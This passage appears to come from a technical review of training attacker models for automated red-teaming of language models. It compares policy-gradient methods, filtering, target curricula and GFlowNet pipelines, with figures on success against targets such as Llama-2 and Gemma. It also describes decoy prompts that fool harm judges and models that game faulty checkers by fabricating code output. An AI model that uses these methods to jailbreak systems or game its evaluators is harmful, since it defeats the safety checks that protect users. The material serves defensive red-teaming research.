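Ordinary GRPO reached 0.73. Training on successes alone, which resembles filtering with fresh samples, did almost as well, but the model stopped reasoning and gave very short answers. Reducing the weight on failures without removing them worked best. This method sets the weight to the ratio of positive to negative advantages in the batch, with a minimum of 0.4. The minimum applies until successes make up about 29% of the informative groups, so the weight is effectively fixed at 0.4 when successes are rarest.

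Sana and colleagues argue that a failed answer can contain mostly sound reasoning, which the update then discourages. The same should apply to attackers. If the target samples its replies at random, a pattern that works one time in ten can easily be penalized by chance in a small group. Sana and colleagues also argue that failures dominate the update because they are more numerous, but this explanation is incomplete and less convincing, because the advantages in a group cancel out however few successes it contains.

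In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) shows how quickly policy-gradient methods deteriorate as rewards become sparser. A small model had to reverse a sequence made up of two distinct symbols, and earned a reward only if the whole sequence was right. Random guessing succeeds once in 128 attempts for sequences of length seven and once in 1,024 for length ten. With eight attempts per sequence, about 6% of groups would be informative at the start for length seven and 0.8% for length ten.

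| Method | Error, seven symbols | Error, ten symbols |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.0% | over 95% |
| GRPO | 14.5% | 50.4% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | 66.6% | over 95% |
| Target policy optimization (TPO) | 6.9% | 7.4% |

TPO multiplies each sample's current probability by the exponential of its standardized score to get a target distribution over the group, then fits the model to that target by maximum likelihood. This is the formula behind probabilistic rejection sampling, but TPO applies it within one group and weights samples instead of keeping or discarding them. A group of failures still provides no new information, because its target is the old distribution. TPO's advantage must therefore come from making better use of the few informative groups. This suggests that maximum-likelihood fitting, which filtering also uses, can work well with sparse rewards, but Kaddour didn't test TPO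 on attackers.

The KL penalty kept GRPO stable in Kaddour's experiment but blocked progress in Red-TTT. A penalty that keeps the model from drifting when the signal is weak can also keep it from reaching prompts that the starting model rarely writes.

### Starting with easier behaviors

Another remedy is to train on behaviors the attacker can sometimes elicit. *David vs. Goliath* ran the untrained attacker 100 times on each candidate task and kept 70 tasks on which it succeeded 6% to 20% of the time and more than half of the failures included a refusal. The refusal condition excluded tasks on which attacks failed mainly because the agent was confused or incapable. On the selected tasks, the chance that a group of 16 attempts included no success was at most 37%.

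The 41 test tasks were much harder. The untrained attacker's average success rate on them was 1.7%, so about three-quarters of groups would have contained no success. The attacker never trained on these tasks, so its high success rate on them shows that what it learned on moderately difficult tasks carried over to tasks from which it could have learned little directly.

Filtering benefits from the same selection. A developer can measure the attack success rate for each behavior in a first round of sampling, then focus the next round on behaviors with moderate rates. The harder behaviors should return to the training list as the attacker improves.

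### Moving from easier to harder targets

The developer can also keep the behaviors fixed and change the target. *David vs. Goliath* trained its attacker on two versions of the same agent in equal proportion, one with extra instructions to be vigilant about security. The easier version can supply successes while the attacker still fails against the stricter one.

Yin and colleagues trained one prompt-injection attacker against a sequence of increasingly robust models, changing only the target between stages. When they trained directly against the hardest target, the attacker never succeeded and learned nothing, even though their training algorithm was designed for rare successes. Training on an undefended model and the hardest target together also failed. With suitable intermediate targets, the attacker's ASR@10 against the hardest target reached 45.0%. The staged attacker had more training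 in total, but more direct training wouldn't have closed the gap if those updates carried no learning signal.

Ordering the targets by difficulty wasn't enough on its own. Without one of the intermediate targets, the final ASR@10 was only 1.6%. An attacker that had mastered a weak target could still fail completely against a much stronger one, which brought back the original problem of almost every attack failing. Each stage worked only if the attacker already had some success against the next target. A developer can easily check this by testing the attacker on that target before training against it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a related effect, in which attackers trained against a relatively strong target transferred better to other models. Easy targets are therefore useful early on, but training should continue against stronger ones.

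A curriculum over targets should also help filtering, which may be able to handle larger jumps in difficulty than policy-gradient training can. If the attacker succeeds against the next target once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,536 prompts has only a 14% chance of containing a success. A developer who can generate a million prompts would collect about 100 successes and could fine-tune on them. MART had an unplanned curriculum of this kind, because its target became more robust in every round. Ge and colleagues stopped when about 10% of the attacks still worked, but at that rate a larger batch could have kept the attacker learning longer.

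## When the harm judge is wrong

The judge's mistakes matter more when real successes are rarer. Suppose 1% of an attacker's prompts succeed, and the judge correctly marks 90% of successes but also marks 2% of failures as successes. Of 10,000 prompts, 100 succeed and 9,900 fail. A filter keeps 90 of the successes and 198 of the failures, so only 31% of the prompts in the training set are real successes.

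The table repeats the calculation for other success rates.

| True success rate | Rate according to the judge | Share of kept prompts that really succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 46% | 98% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 0 | 2.0% | 0 |

Judge errors limit how much a developer can gain by collecting rare successes. At a true success rate of 0.1%, 100,000 prompts would yield about 90 real successes and 2,000 false ones. Keeping the same number of prompts for every behavior worsens the problem, because most of the prompts kept for the hardest behaviors are then false successes.

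Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted one of its solutions, and had experts re-examine accepted solutions. The experts rejected 28% of the solutions to problems that had needed two attempts, 35% for three or four attempts, and 49% for five to eight.

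### Random errors mostly slow learning

Some errors are random. The target may happen to give an unusually harmful reply, or the judge may give different verdicts on the same reply. Other errors are systematic, meaning they depend on some property of the prompt or reply. An attacker can learn to cause systematic errors but not random ones.

Let s be a prompt's true success rate, t the judge's sensitivity (the share of successes it recognizes) and f its false-positive rate. The expected reward is

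t·s + f·(1 − s) = f + (t − f)·s.

If the judge's false positive rate f and true positive rate t are the same for every prompt, a policy gradient's baseline cancels the constant f. A prompt's expected advantage is then (t − f) times the difference between its true success rate and the average one. The judge's errors weaken the signal, here to 0.88 of full strength, but don't change the expected ranking of prompts.

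Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that the sign of t − f determines whether GRPO makes a model better or worse. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code and deliberately corrupted its rewards. The model improved when t − f was positive and got worse when it was negative. When successes are rare, false positives also inflate the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. In the example with a 1% true success rate, this cuts the average difference in advantage between a success and a failure from 10.1 to 5.3 in large groups.

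Random false positives delay filtering too. Filtering has no baseline, so they stay in the training set. They do little harm in the first fine-tuning step, because randomly accepted failures are a sample of the attacker's ordinary prompts, whose gradients average zero. But fine-tuning continues until the attacker reproduces the whole set, including the failures. If every prompt either always works or never does, a perfectly fitted attacker would succeed 31% of the time after one round, compared with 100% under a perfect judge. A second round would raise this to 95%, because each round multiplies the odds of a real success by t/f, or 45.

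In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model for one round on 1,300 of its own solutions to programming problems, varying the share that were correct. The model's success rate on new problems rose by 7.4 points when all the solutions were correct, 3.6 when half were, and 1.9 when a quarter were. The gain was almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions. If attackers respond in the same way, a training set with 31% real successes would produce about a third of the gain from a set containing only real successes.

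Missed successes harm filtering much less than false positives do. When Zhou and colleagues hid three-quarters of the correct solutions to each problem but still filled the training set, performance fell by only 0.03 points, compared with 1.58 points when a quarter of the set was false positives. A developer who uses filtering can therefore use a judge that rejects many real successes, provided the attacker can generate enough prompts to replace them.

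GRPO treats a missed success as a failure and gives it a negative advantage, which makes a working prompt less likely. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, missed successes led to larger GRPO updates than false positives did at equal t − f, and those updates pushed the model away from correct solutions. False positives can still do more damage overall. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that Rad and colleagues' model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were missed successes, with t − f at 0.3 in both cases. The model scored 20.8 with clean rewards.

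Random noise in the harm judge's scores delays the attacker's learning and may also leave it weaker at the end of training, because the developer has a limited number of updates and a KL penalty can make the attacker settle at a weaker level. In theory, without these two constraints, the noise would only delay learning.

### Prompts that reliably fool the judge

Neither method protects the attacker from judge errors when f varies between prompts. Suppose 1% of an attacker's prompts are working attacks that succeed half the time, and 0.1% are decoys, which always fail but are always accepted by the judge. The rest always fail, and the judge wrongly accepts 2% of them. With t still at 90%, a working attack has an expected score of 0.46 and a decoy scores 1. The table shows what happens if fine-tuning fits each round's kept prompts perfectly.

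| Round of filtering | Success according to the judge | True success | Share of decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 14% | 9% | 4% |
| 2 | 56% | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | 73% | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 83% | 15% | 69% |
| 6 | 95% | 4% | 91% |

The first two rounds help because they mostly remove failed prompts that don't fool the judge. After that, decoys displace working attacks, and the true success rate falls while the judged rate keeps rising. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) describes repeated self-training in general as removing only the errors a judge can detect.

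A baseline doesn't help, because it subtracts the same amount from both kinds of prompt and the decoy still scores 0.54 more. A moderate KL penalty doesn't help either. At the KL-regularized optimum with α = 0.2, the odds of generating a decoy rather than a working attack are 15 times their starting value, compared with 10 times after three rounds of filtering.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such failures in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained small models on arithmetic with a variant of GRPO and added specific faults to an otherwise exact checker. With a correct checker, accuracy reached 85.6%, according to Gupta and Joshi. Accuracy stalled at 64.3% when the checker also accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python".

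The two words had such different effects because of the behavior that came with them. A model could open with "Certainly" and still do the arithmetic, but the models rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up its output. A checker's error rate at the start of training did not reliably predict how much damage it would do. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but led to worse results.

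These faults were artificial, but trained models also find real ones. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against a language-model judge in which 94% of the model's outputs became the same two-word phrase. Exploiting a judge's faults is harder for an attacker, which must usually do so through the target's reply. But targets readily answer harmless requests, so an attacker could learn to request text that only sounds dangerous.

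### Why the best score is too good

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores favors prompts that were lucky as well as prompts that are good. Suppose a score is the sum of a prompt's true quality and independent noise, both normally distributed with mean zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true quality of a prompt with score z as

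z · Var(quality) / ( Var(quality) + Var(noise) ).

If a prompt's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the highest-scoring of 16 prompts has an average score of 2.50 but an average true quality of only 1.25. For the highest-scoring of 1,000, the average score is 4.58 and the average true quality is 2.29. More sampling still finds better prompts, but the score overstates their quality by a growing amount.

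Scores of 0 or 1 have the same problem. In the earlier example of two patterns that succeed 50% and 10% of the time, every kept prompt had succeeded once, but only 24% would succeed on a second try. A developer should therefore measure attack success on fresh replies, not the ones used for selection.

#### Over-optimization in reward models

Gao and colleagues found that true quality can fall as selection against a learned reward model gets stronger, which never happens with this kind of noise. They used the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true score, in place of human judgment, and trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimized a language model's answers against the imitations, using either PPO or best-of-n search with the language model frozen. The true score first rose and then fell, even as the imitation's score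 kept rising.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed

d · (a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d · (a − b·log d) for PPO,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at zero by twice that distance. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage.

PPO moved much further from the starting model than best-of-n did for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal imitation scores. PPO at first had the larger gap between imitation and true score, but later reached a higher true score than best-of-n. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the true score at a given divergence from the starting model, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the settings.

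Picking the best of 16 prompts from a frozen attacker shifts the prompt distribution by a KL divergence of at most 1.84 nats, however bad the judge is. Rejection sampling fine-tuning has no such built-in limit, because each further round can move the attacker further away from the original model. Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve is therefore weak evidence about repeated rejection sampling fine-tuning.

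Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived how much optimization a reward model can support. If people or a stronger model have compared M pairs of answers to train it, and K is the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) ).

Once the divergence K exceeds about log M, where M is the number of comparisons, further optimization brings no more real improvement and risks making things worse. Since the divergence of best-of-n grows as log n, ten times as many comparisons would justify roughly ten times as many samples. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the results fitted the predicted dependence on M about equally well under best-of-n and under a reweighting of samples that approximates KL-regularized reinforcement learning. The experiments didn't include training a policy, so the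 agreement between the methods applies to ideal optimization.

### How often harm judges are wrong

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four harm judges with human labels on about 6,600 replies from four targets. On subsets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were on average only slightly more accurate than chance. The study included only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful, so it left out the obvious refusals, on which judges do much better. But replies that have already passed one judge are the ones that matter to a developer who filters.

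The errors also changed which attack looked best. One attack makes random changes to a request up to 10,000 times and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. In one comparison, it had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after correcting for false positives. As the attacks ran longer, human ratings of harm stayed mostly flat, so much of the apparent progress may have come from the judge's mistakes.

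Judges also miss real harm. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of a reply could raise a judge's false negative rate by up to 24 percentage points. Training could therefore steer an attacker away from prompts that draw harmful replies in a style the judge misses.

### Testing a prompt more than once

The simplest safeguard against random errors is to get another reply from the target and judge it too. In the opening example, if the 1% of prompts that succeed do so every time and the judge's errors are independent, retesting the 288 kept prompts and requiring a second success leaves 81 real successes and about four false ones. This raises the share of real successes from 31% to 95% with only 288 more replies. Retesting doesn't remove prompts that fool the judge every time, and it discards many prompts that work only occasionally.

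A policy-gradient developer can also retest only the apparent successes, or average the scores of several replies to every prompt. In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) average the logarithm of the judge's probability of harm, which favors prompts that consistently draw replies judged harmful. Two replies with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 average 0.5, but averaging their logarithms is equivalent to a score of about 0.1. Lee and colleagues warn that weighting the harm score too heavily can still lead the attacker to unnatural prompts that exploit the judge, so their reward also favors prompts that are likely under the starting model.

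### Adding a second judge

A second judge with the same error rates would also raise the share of real successes to 95%, but only if its errors were independent of the first judge's. If it accepted half of the first judge's false positives, 99 would remain alongside the 81 real successes, and the share would be 45%.

Judges tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, when all the other judges misread a reply, the remaining judge was right at most about a third of the time, and averaging the judges' scores didn't clearly make them match human ratings. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent judges. Rao and colleagues had two language models re-examine the same kinds of accepted solutions as the experts. On the hardest problems, the experts rejected 49% of the solutions, while the models rejected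 24% and 13%.

A second judge can still expose part of the problem, as rescoring with Gemini did for Red-TTT. The second judge probably works best if it checks something different from the first. Varying the scoring rules during training may also help, since Padmakumar and colleagues saw more reward gaming with a single detector than with many sets of questions.

### Raising the threshold

A stricter threshold helps only if higher scores indicate more harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested this with AUROC, the probability that a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one. Chance is 0.5, and one judge's AUROC on replies from Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. At those values, no threshold can separate harmful from harmless replies well. Best-of-n selects for the highest scores, so it may even favor the judge's largest mistakes. Requiring only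 a fixed minimum score, as DiveR-CT does, reduces that risk.

Requiring stronger evidence is more promising than requiring a higher score. In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, training on programs that passed every test raised success on new problems by 5.2 points, compared with 2.1 points for the same number of programs that passed at least half the tests but not all. In red teaming, a program can run a comparable check when the attack is meant to cause a specific action, such as an agent sending a file. It is harder to write tests for whether a written answer is harmful.

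*HARDTESTGEN* (2025) found that more accurate programming tests led to better models after both rejection sampling and reinforcement learning, although rejection sampling still lowered first-attempt accuracy somewhat.

### Human audits

A developer can have people label a random sample of the prompts the judge accepted to estimate what share are real successes. With 100 labels and a true share of 31%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. Multiplying the judged ASR by this share corrects for false positives. In the opening example, 2.9% becomes 0.9%, close to the true 1%. The remaining difference comes from successes the judge missed, which people can find only by labeling some rejected prompts.

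The judge needs auditing during training as well as before it, because the attacker's prompts change and may move toward the judge's weak points. In rejection sampling, the natural time for an audit is between rounds, before false positives enter the training set. Policy-gradient training updates the attacker continually, so the developer has to either pause training for an audit or audit saved versions, then return to an earlier version if the true success rate has fallen.

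Occasional correct scores may not be enough to prevent a training run from failing. Egashira and colleagues replaced the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker in one step out of ten largely fixed the runs that had stalled. The runs that had collapsed needed it in every other step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work. People could hardly label half the prompts in a large training run, so human audits are more useful for detecting a problem and deciding when to stop than for correcting the training.

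The labels can also improve the judge. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, the average number of false positives during GRPO training fell from 655 to 42 after the judge was fine-tuned on phrases known to fool it, and none of the eight runs that had previously collapsed did so again. A new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judges 9% to 31% of the time. The experiment used mathematics problems and one pairing of model and judge, so a red team would need to repeat the search and the fine-tuning as its own attacker changes.

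## Pipelines that use both methods

A developer can combine fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in either order, and some pipelines use both orders. Fine-tuning first lets reinforcement learning start from an attacker that already succeeds sometimes. With reinforcement learning first, the developer uses it to explore, collects the successful prompts, and fine-tunes a fresh attacker on them.

### Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning

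Researchers usually call a first round of fine-tuning a warm start. It makes successes less rare, but it also has a lasting effect on the kinds of attack the model produces. During reinforcement learning, a KL penalty pulls the attacker toward the fine-tuned model, so any kind of attack that fine-tuning made rare stays rare unless it earns a much higher reward than the others.

Perez and colleagues used the attacker's own successes for this step, which made it a round of rejection sampling. In the two pipelines below, the attacker instead learns to imitate examples from other sources, so the results show the benefit of a warm start but not of filtering the attacker's own outputs.

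#### Jailbreak-R1

Guo and colleagues trained Jailbreak-R1 in three stages. They first chose 2,000 varied jailbreak prompts from a public collection and had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write a plan and then a new attack modeled on each prompt. They fine-tuned the same model on the results, selecting examples for variety and for sticking to their goal, not for success against a target.

The second stage uses GRPO but no target. The attacker earns a reward for pursuing its assigned goal and for writing a prompt that differs from the others in its group. In the third stage, it earns 1 plus the diversity reward for a successful attack and nothing for a failed one. To make successes less rare, Guo and colleagues weakened the target by fine-tuning it on 100 harmful answers. They made three versions and trained the attacker against the weakest first. When they trained it against the original target instead,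 the reward never rose steadily.

The full attacker succeeded on 65.2% of HarmBench behaviors, averaged over eight targets, compared with 55.9% for a version that skipped the first stage. The warm start raised the success rate by between 5 and 16.5 percentage points on seven targets and lowered it by two points on Vicuna-7B, the easiest target. It also made the prompts more varied on all eight targets.

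The attacker without a warm start averaged 1.72 attempts per success, compared with 2.05 for the attacker with one. The warm start therefore seems to have helped mainly by letting the attacker succeed on more behaviors, including some that took several attempts. The second stage reduced the number of attempts but barely changed the success rate. The third stage raised the success rate but somewhat reduced variety.

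#### Investigator agents

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* trains attackers, which it calls investigators, to work backward from a reply to a prompt. The researchers recorded the target's replies to ordinary user prompts and fine-tuned the attacker to predict each prompt from its reply. Given the opening of a harmful reply, the attacker can then write a prompt that might lead to that reply.

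In the next stage, DPO, the attacker generates several prompts for the same reply and learns to prefer those that make the target more likely to give it. This requires access to the target's output probabilities. For harmful behaviors, a judge also checks that the reply is harmful.

The last stage repeats DPO several times, each time starting again from the supervised attacker, with the reward

log p(y | x) − λ · log π_prev(x | y).

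Here p(y | x) is the target's probability of giving reply y to prompt x, and π_prev is a mixture of the attackers from earlier rounds. The second term lowers the reward for prompts that those attackers were likely to write, so the new attacker in each round has to find a different strategy. The final attacker is a mixture of the attackers from all rounds.

The table shows results on 50 harmful behaviors against Llama-3.1-8B. For each behavior, the researchers sampled 25 prompts and kept the one that made the desired reply most probable.

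| Attacker | Success | Entropy of its prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 42% | 0.333 |
| After DPO | 98% | 0.299 |
| Second round, with the penalty | 88% | 0.287 |
| Third round | 80% | 0.394 |
| Fourth round | 86% | 0.551 |
| Mixture of all rounds | 98% | 2.079 |

DPO accounts for all the gain in success. The later attackers were weaker, and none was much more varied than the first. But they had converged on different strategies, so the mixture was far more varied than any single attacker.

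That variety can make a search more effective. In a test where the attacker had to make the target produce an exact passage of text, the mixture's prompts scored worse on average than the DPO attacker's (a log-probability of −1.15 versus −0.92), but the best prompt in each of its samples scored better (−0.53 versus −0.62).

The later stages add little when the warm start is already strong. On a set of common misconceptions, the supervised attacker got the target to state the falsehood in 81.7% of cases. DPO raised this to 83.7% and the mixture to 85.2%.

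The choice of warm-start data had a large effect on how well the attacks transferred to another model. The researchers warm-started one attacker on real user conversations, which may include human-written jailbreaks, and another on a fully synthetic set. After DPO, both attackers succeeded on all 50 behaviors against the training target, Llama-3.1-8B. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompts from the attacker warm-started on real conversations worked on 26% of behaviors, while prompts from the other worked on none. A developer who tests only against the training target could easily miss this difference.

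### Exploring first and fine-tuning a fresh attacker

During training, an attacker can write more kinds of successful attack than it still writes at the end. Lee and colleagues explore with a GFlowNet, filter all the prompts it wrote during training, and fine-tune a fresh attacker on those that remain.

#### The GFlowNet objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the attacker with the highest average reward. A GFlowNet (generative flow network) instead tries to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee and colleagues define the reward as

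R(x) = q(x)^(1/β) · π₀(x)^(1/γ),

where π₀ is the starting attacker and q(x) is the geometric mean of the judge's harm probabilities over several replies. They used five replies, with β = 0.1 and γ = 1, so the reward is π₀(x) · q(x)¹⁰. Suppose two prompts are equally likely under the starting attacker and have harm scores of 0.95 and 0.70. The trained attacker should write the first about 21 times as often as the second, whereas an attacker that only maximized harm would never write the second.

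To turn rewards into probabilities, the developer has to divide by Z, the sum of R(x) over all possible prompts. Nobody can compute this sum, so the attacker learns an estimate of log Z along with its weights. The loss for one prompt is

L(x) = ( log Z + log π(x) − log R(x) )².

It is zero for every prompt exactly when π(x) = R(x)/Z. A step that reduces it changes the weights in proportion to

( log R(x) − log π(x) − log Z ) · ∇log π(x).

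This resembles a policy gradient with log R(x) − log π(x) as the reward and log Z as the baseline. A prompt's reward falls as the prompt becomes more likely, and once its probability exceeds R(x)/Z, the update lowers that probability.

With γ = 1, the target distribution is the KL-regularized optimum for a reward of log q and a penalty weight of 0.1. Ten rounds of perfectly fitted rejection sampling would also produce it if the filter accepted each prompt with probability q(x). The method differs in how it trains the attacker. Its loss has the same solution whichever model wrote the training prompts, so the attacker can learn from old prompts without PPO's probability ratio or clipping.

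#### The replay buffer and the two filters

Lee and colleagues used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 as the attacker. They first fine-tuned it on 3,003 harmful prompts from two public datasets, so this pipeline also has a warm start.

Exploration then ran for 5,000 steps with 128 prompts per step. About half of the prompts were new and the rest came from a replay buffer, so the attacker wrote roughly 320,000 new prompts. Some of these were sampled at a random temperature between 0.5 and 2 to encourage unusual wording.

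A prompt entered the final training set if its harm score was above 0.7 and its log-probability under the starting attacker was above −100. The log-probability filter removes gibberish but is lenient, since a 20-token prompt passes if its tokens have a typical probability of at least 0.7%. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, 9,021 prompts passed both filters, about 3% of those generated.

Finally, Lee and colleagues returned to the warm-started attacker and fine-tuned it on these prompts by maximum likelihood. This step evens out the exaggerated differences in how often the GFlowNet generates each prompt. In their example, three grammatical prompts have almost identical harm scores but log-probabilities of −83, −88 and −26. At γ = 1, the GFlowNet should generate the third more than 10²⁴ times as often as either of the others. All three pass the filters, and fine-tuning then gives them equal weight.

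The final stage also makes the result less dependent on β. With the GFlowNet alone, the attacks were either varied but weak or strong but repetitive, depending on β. After the final stage, they were strong and varied across the tested range.

#### Results against Gemma-2b-it

The table shows the share of 1,024 prompts that drew a harmful reply, averaged over five runs. Lee and colleagues trained the attackers against Gemma-2b-it and then tried the same prompts on ten other models, three of which are in the table. REINFORCE is the basic policy-gradient method, used here with a KL penalty.

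| Attacker | Gemma-2b-it | Llama-2-7b-chat | Llama-3-70b-instruct | Mistral-7b-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 shown five example attacks | 18.31% | 8.13% | 20.34% | 25.48% |
| Warm start only | 3.94% | 0.17% | 2.08% | 6.26% |
| REINFORCE | 98.45% | 0% | 0% | 90.81% |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GFlowNet only | 11.57% | 5.15% | 13.21% | 43.64% |
| GFlowNet, then fine-tuning | 85.16% | 27.39% | 52.01% | 66.63% |

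REINFORCE had the highest success rate against the training target, Gemma-2b-it, but it produced almost the same prompt every time. That prompt also worked on Mistral, but on none of the other nine models. The full pipeline's success rate was 13 points lower than REINFORCE's on Gemma-2b-it but higher on every other model except Mistral.

The GFlowNet alone did worse than an untrained GPT-2 shown five examples, both on Gemma-2b-it and on nine of the ten other models. But it found successful prompts during training, and the final stage used them to train an attacker that succeeded more than seven times as often as the GFlowNet alone.

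The variety also helped in defense. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a separate copy of Gemma-2b-it for each method to refuse that method's prompts. The copy trained on the full pipeline's prompts was the most robust to the other reinforcement learning attackers, and no other copy withstood the full pipeline's attacks.

Lee and colleagues also reused stored prompts to attack new targets. They scored the prompts against each target, filtered them again and repeated only the final stage. On five new targets, this worked better than using the original attacker unchanged.

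The results depend on the judge, which was the safety classifier Llama-Guard for the safety-trained targets. When Lee and colleagues replaced it with a hate-speech classifier during training, the attacker learned to write prompts that Llama-2 refused. In four published examples, Llama-Guard scored the exchange at most 0.02, but the hate-speech classifier scored it between 0.72 and 0.96, so a filter set at 0.7 would have kept all four.

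Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the final stage ran for 1,000 steps of 2,048 prompts each, so the attacker saw each of the 9,021 prompts in the stored collection about 227 times. It may have memorized many of them, in which case some of the prompts it generates would be copies from that collection.

#### Was the exploration necessary?

The supervised baseline does not test rejection sampling, because it imitates public datasets and never trains on its own successful prompts. A proper test would sample the same number of prompts from the warm-started attacker, apply the same filters, and run the same final stage.

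At the 3.94% success rate in the table, 320,000 prompts would yield about 12,600 successes against Gemma-2b-it, although the filters would remove some of them. Showing the attacker five examples would raise that to about 58,600. Rejection sampling could therefore have filled a training set without any exploration. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, the warm-started attacker would have found only about 540 successes, so exploration probably mattered much more there.

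When Lee and colleagues replaced the GFlowNet with PPO and novelty rewards against Llama-2-7b-chat, no prompts passed the filters, so the final stage had nothing to train on. They conclude that an explorer that seeks diversity is crucial. But the PPO attacker was also rewarded for diversity, and its prompts were ineffective even though they were more varied than the full pipeline's, with an average embedding distance of 0.85 compared with 0.68. The test shows that this PPO setup failed against a resistant target, but it doesn't show that PPO can never supply a filter with useful prompts.

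### Retraining the target between rounds

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that the GFlowNet pipeline still concentrated on easy kinds of harm. Almost all of its published prompts against one target were questions about how to find where someone lives. To push the attacker toward other attacks, they fine-tuned the target to refuse the ones found so far, which removed the reward for repeating them.

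They did this every 1,000 steps in a run of 5,000. Each time they also emptied the replay buffer and restarted the attacker from its warm start, to keep it from falling back on earlier attack patterns. At the end, they pooled the successful attacks from all five periods and trained a fresh attacker on them. The restarts are an important difference from Tava's experiments, in which a single attacker trained throughout against a target that was also learning, and its attacks still became less varied.

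To compare the plain pipeline with Active Attacks, Yun and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the original target to refuse the plain pipeline's prompts and another to refuse those from Active Attacks, then attacked each copy with the other method. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the target, 31.28% of the Active Attacks prompts succeeded, compared with 0.07% of the plain pipeline's. Both methods had used the same number of reward queries.

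The paper describes this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the ratio means little because one rate is so close to zero. The 31.28% rate also had a standard deviation of about 26 points over three runs. The averages over four targets are steadier, at 28% and 0.2%, and support the same conclusion. Prompts from Active Attacks covered most of what the plain pipeline had found, but not the reverse.

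The extra coverage came with a lower success rate against the original targets. On average, 89% of the Active Attacks prompts succeeded, compared with 97% for the plain pipeline.

The new attacks fell into six of the judge's 11 hazard categories. Embedding distance had not shown how narrow the earlier attackers were, so Yun and colleagues also measured the share of prompt pairs that fall into different categories. This measure counts harmless exchanges as another category, so an attacker with one kind of success and many failures can look varied. It also depends on the judge's labels, and one published example listed as harmful specialized advice is an ordinary question about treating tetanus.

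The prompts were also useful for training other models. Yun and colleagues used those found against the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to fine-tune nine other targets with up to 70 billion parameters. These targets then resisted between 97% and 99% of attacks from all the methods, compared with 56% to nearly 100% when fine-tuned on the plain pipeline's prompts.

### Making the exploration more stable

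Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, worked on the exploration stage itself. They argue that the learned estimate of Z makes training unstable, because an error in it affects the update for every prompt. Their loss compares two prompts, so that Z cancels out:

L(x₁, x₂) = [ log( π(x₁)/π(x₂) ) − log( R(x₁)/R(x₂) ) ]².

If the attacker can generate every possible prompt, this loss is zero for all pairs only when π is proportional to R, so the ideal attacker is unchanged. The update, averaged over a batch, compares each prompt's error with the average error of the others, much as GRPO compares each score with the group's average.

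Two further changes deal with unreliable scores. Kwon and colleagues train the attacker only on pairs whose rewards differ clearly, since a small difference may be noise. At a threshold of 0.5 on the log scale, one reward has to be about 1.65 times the other for the pair to count. They also penalize a prompt for poor fluency only if the average log-probability of its seven least likely tokens is too low. This replaces multiplying the reward by the starting model's probability, so a fluent but unusual prompt is no longer penalized.

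The evaluation used 1,024 prompts per method against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with three runs each. Successful prompts with similar embeddings counted as one attack.

| Attacker | Success | Unique attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Warm start only | 0.2% | 2 |
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 |
| PPO with novelty rewards | 36.8% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 |
| Jailbreak-R1, not retrained | 7.4% | 75 |

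PPO, the GFlowNet and Stable-GFlowNet were about equally strong, so they differed in unique attacks because some produced more varied attacks than others. Nearly all of Jailbreak-R1's roughly 75 successes were unique, and it could have matched Stable-GFlowNet's total with about 1,800 prompts if its successes had stayed that distinct. Kwon and colleagues hadn't trained Jailbreak-R1 against this target, so its low success rate is weak evidence about its training method.

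The warm-started attacker succeeded so rarely that training probably depended on the judge's graded scores.

The ablations show where the improvement came from.

| Version | Unique attacks |
|---|---|
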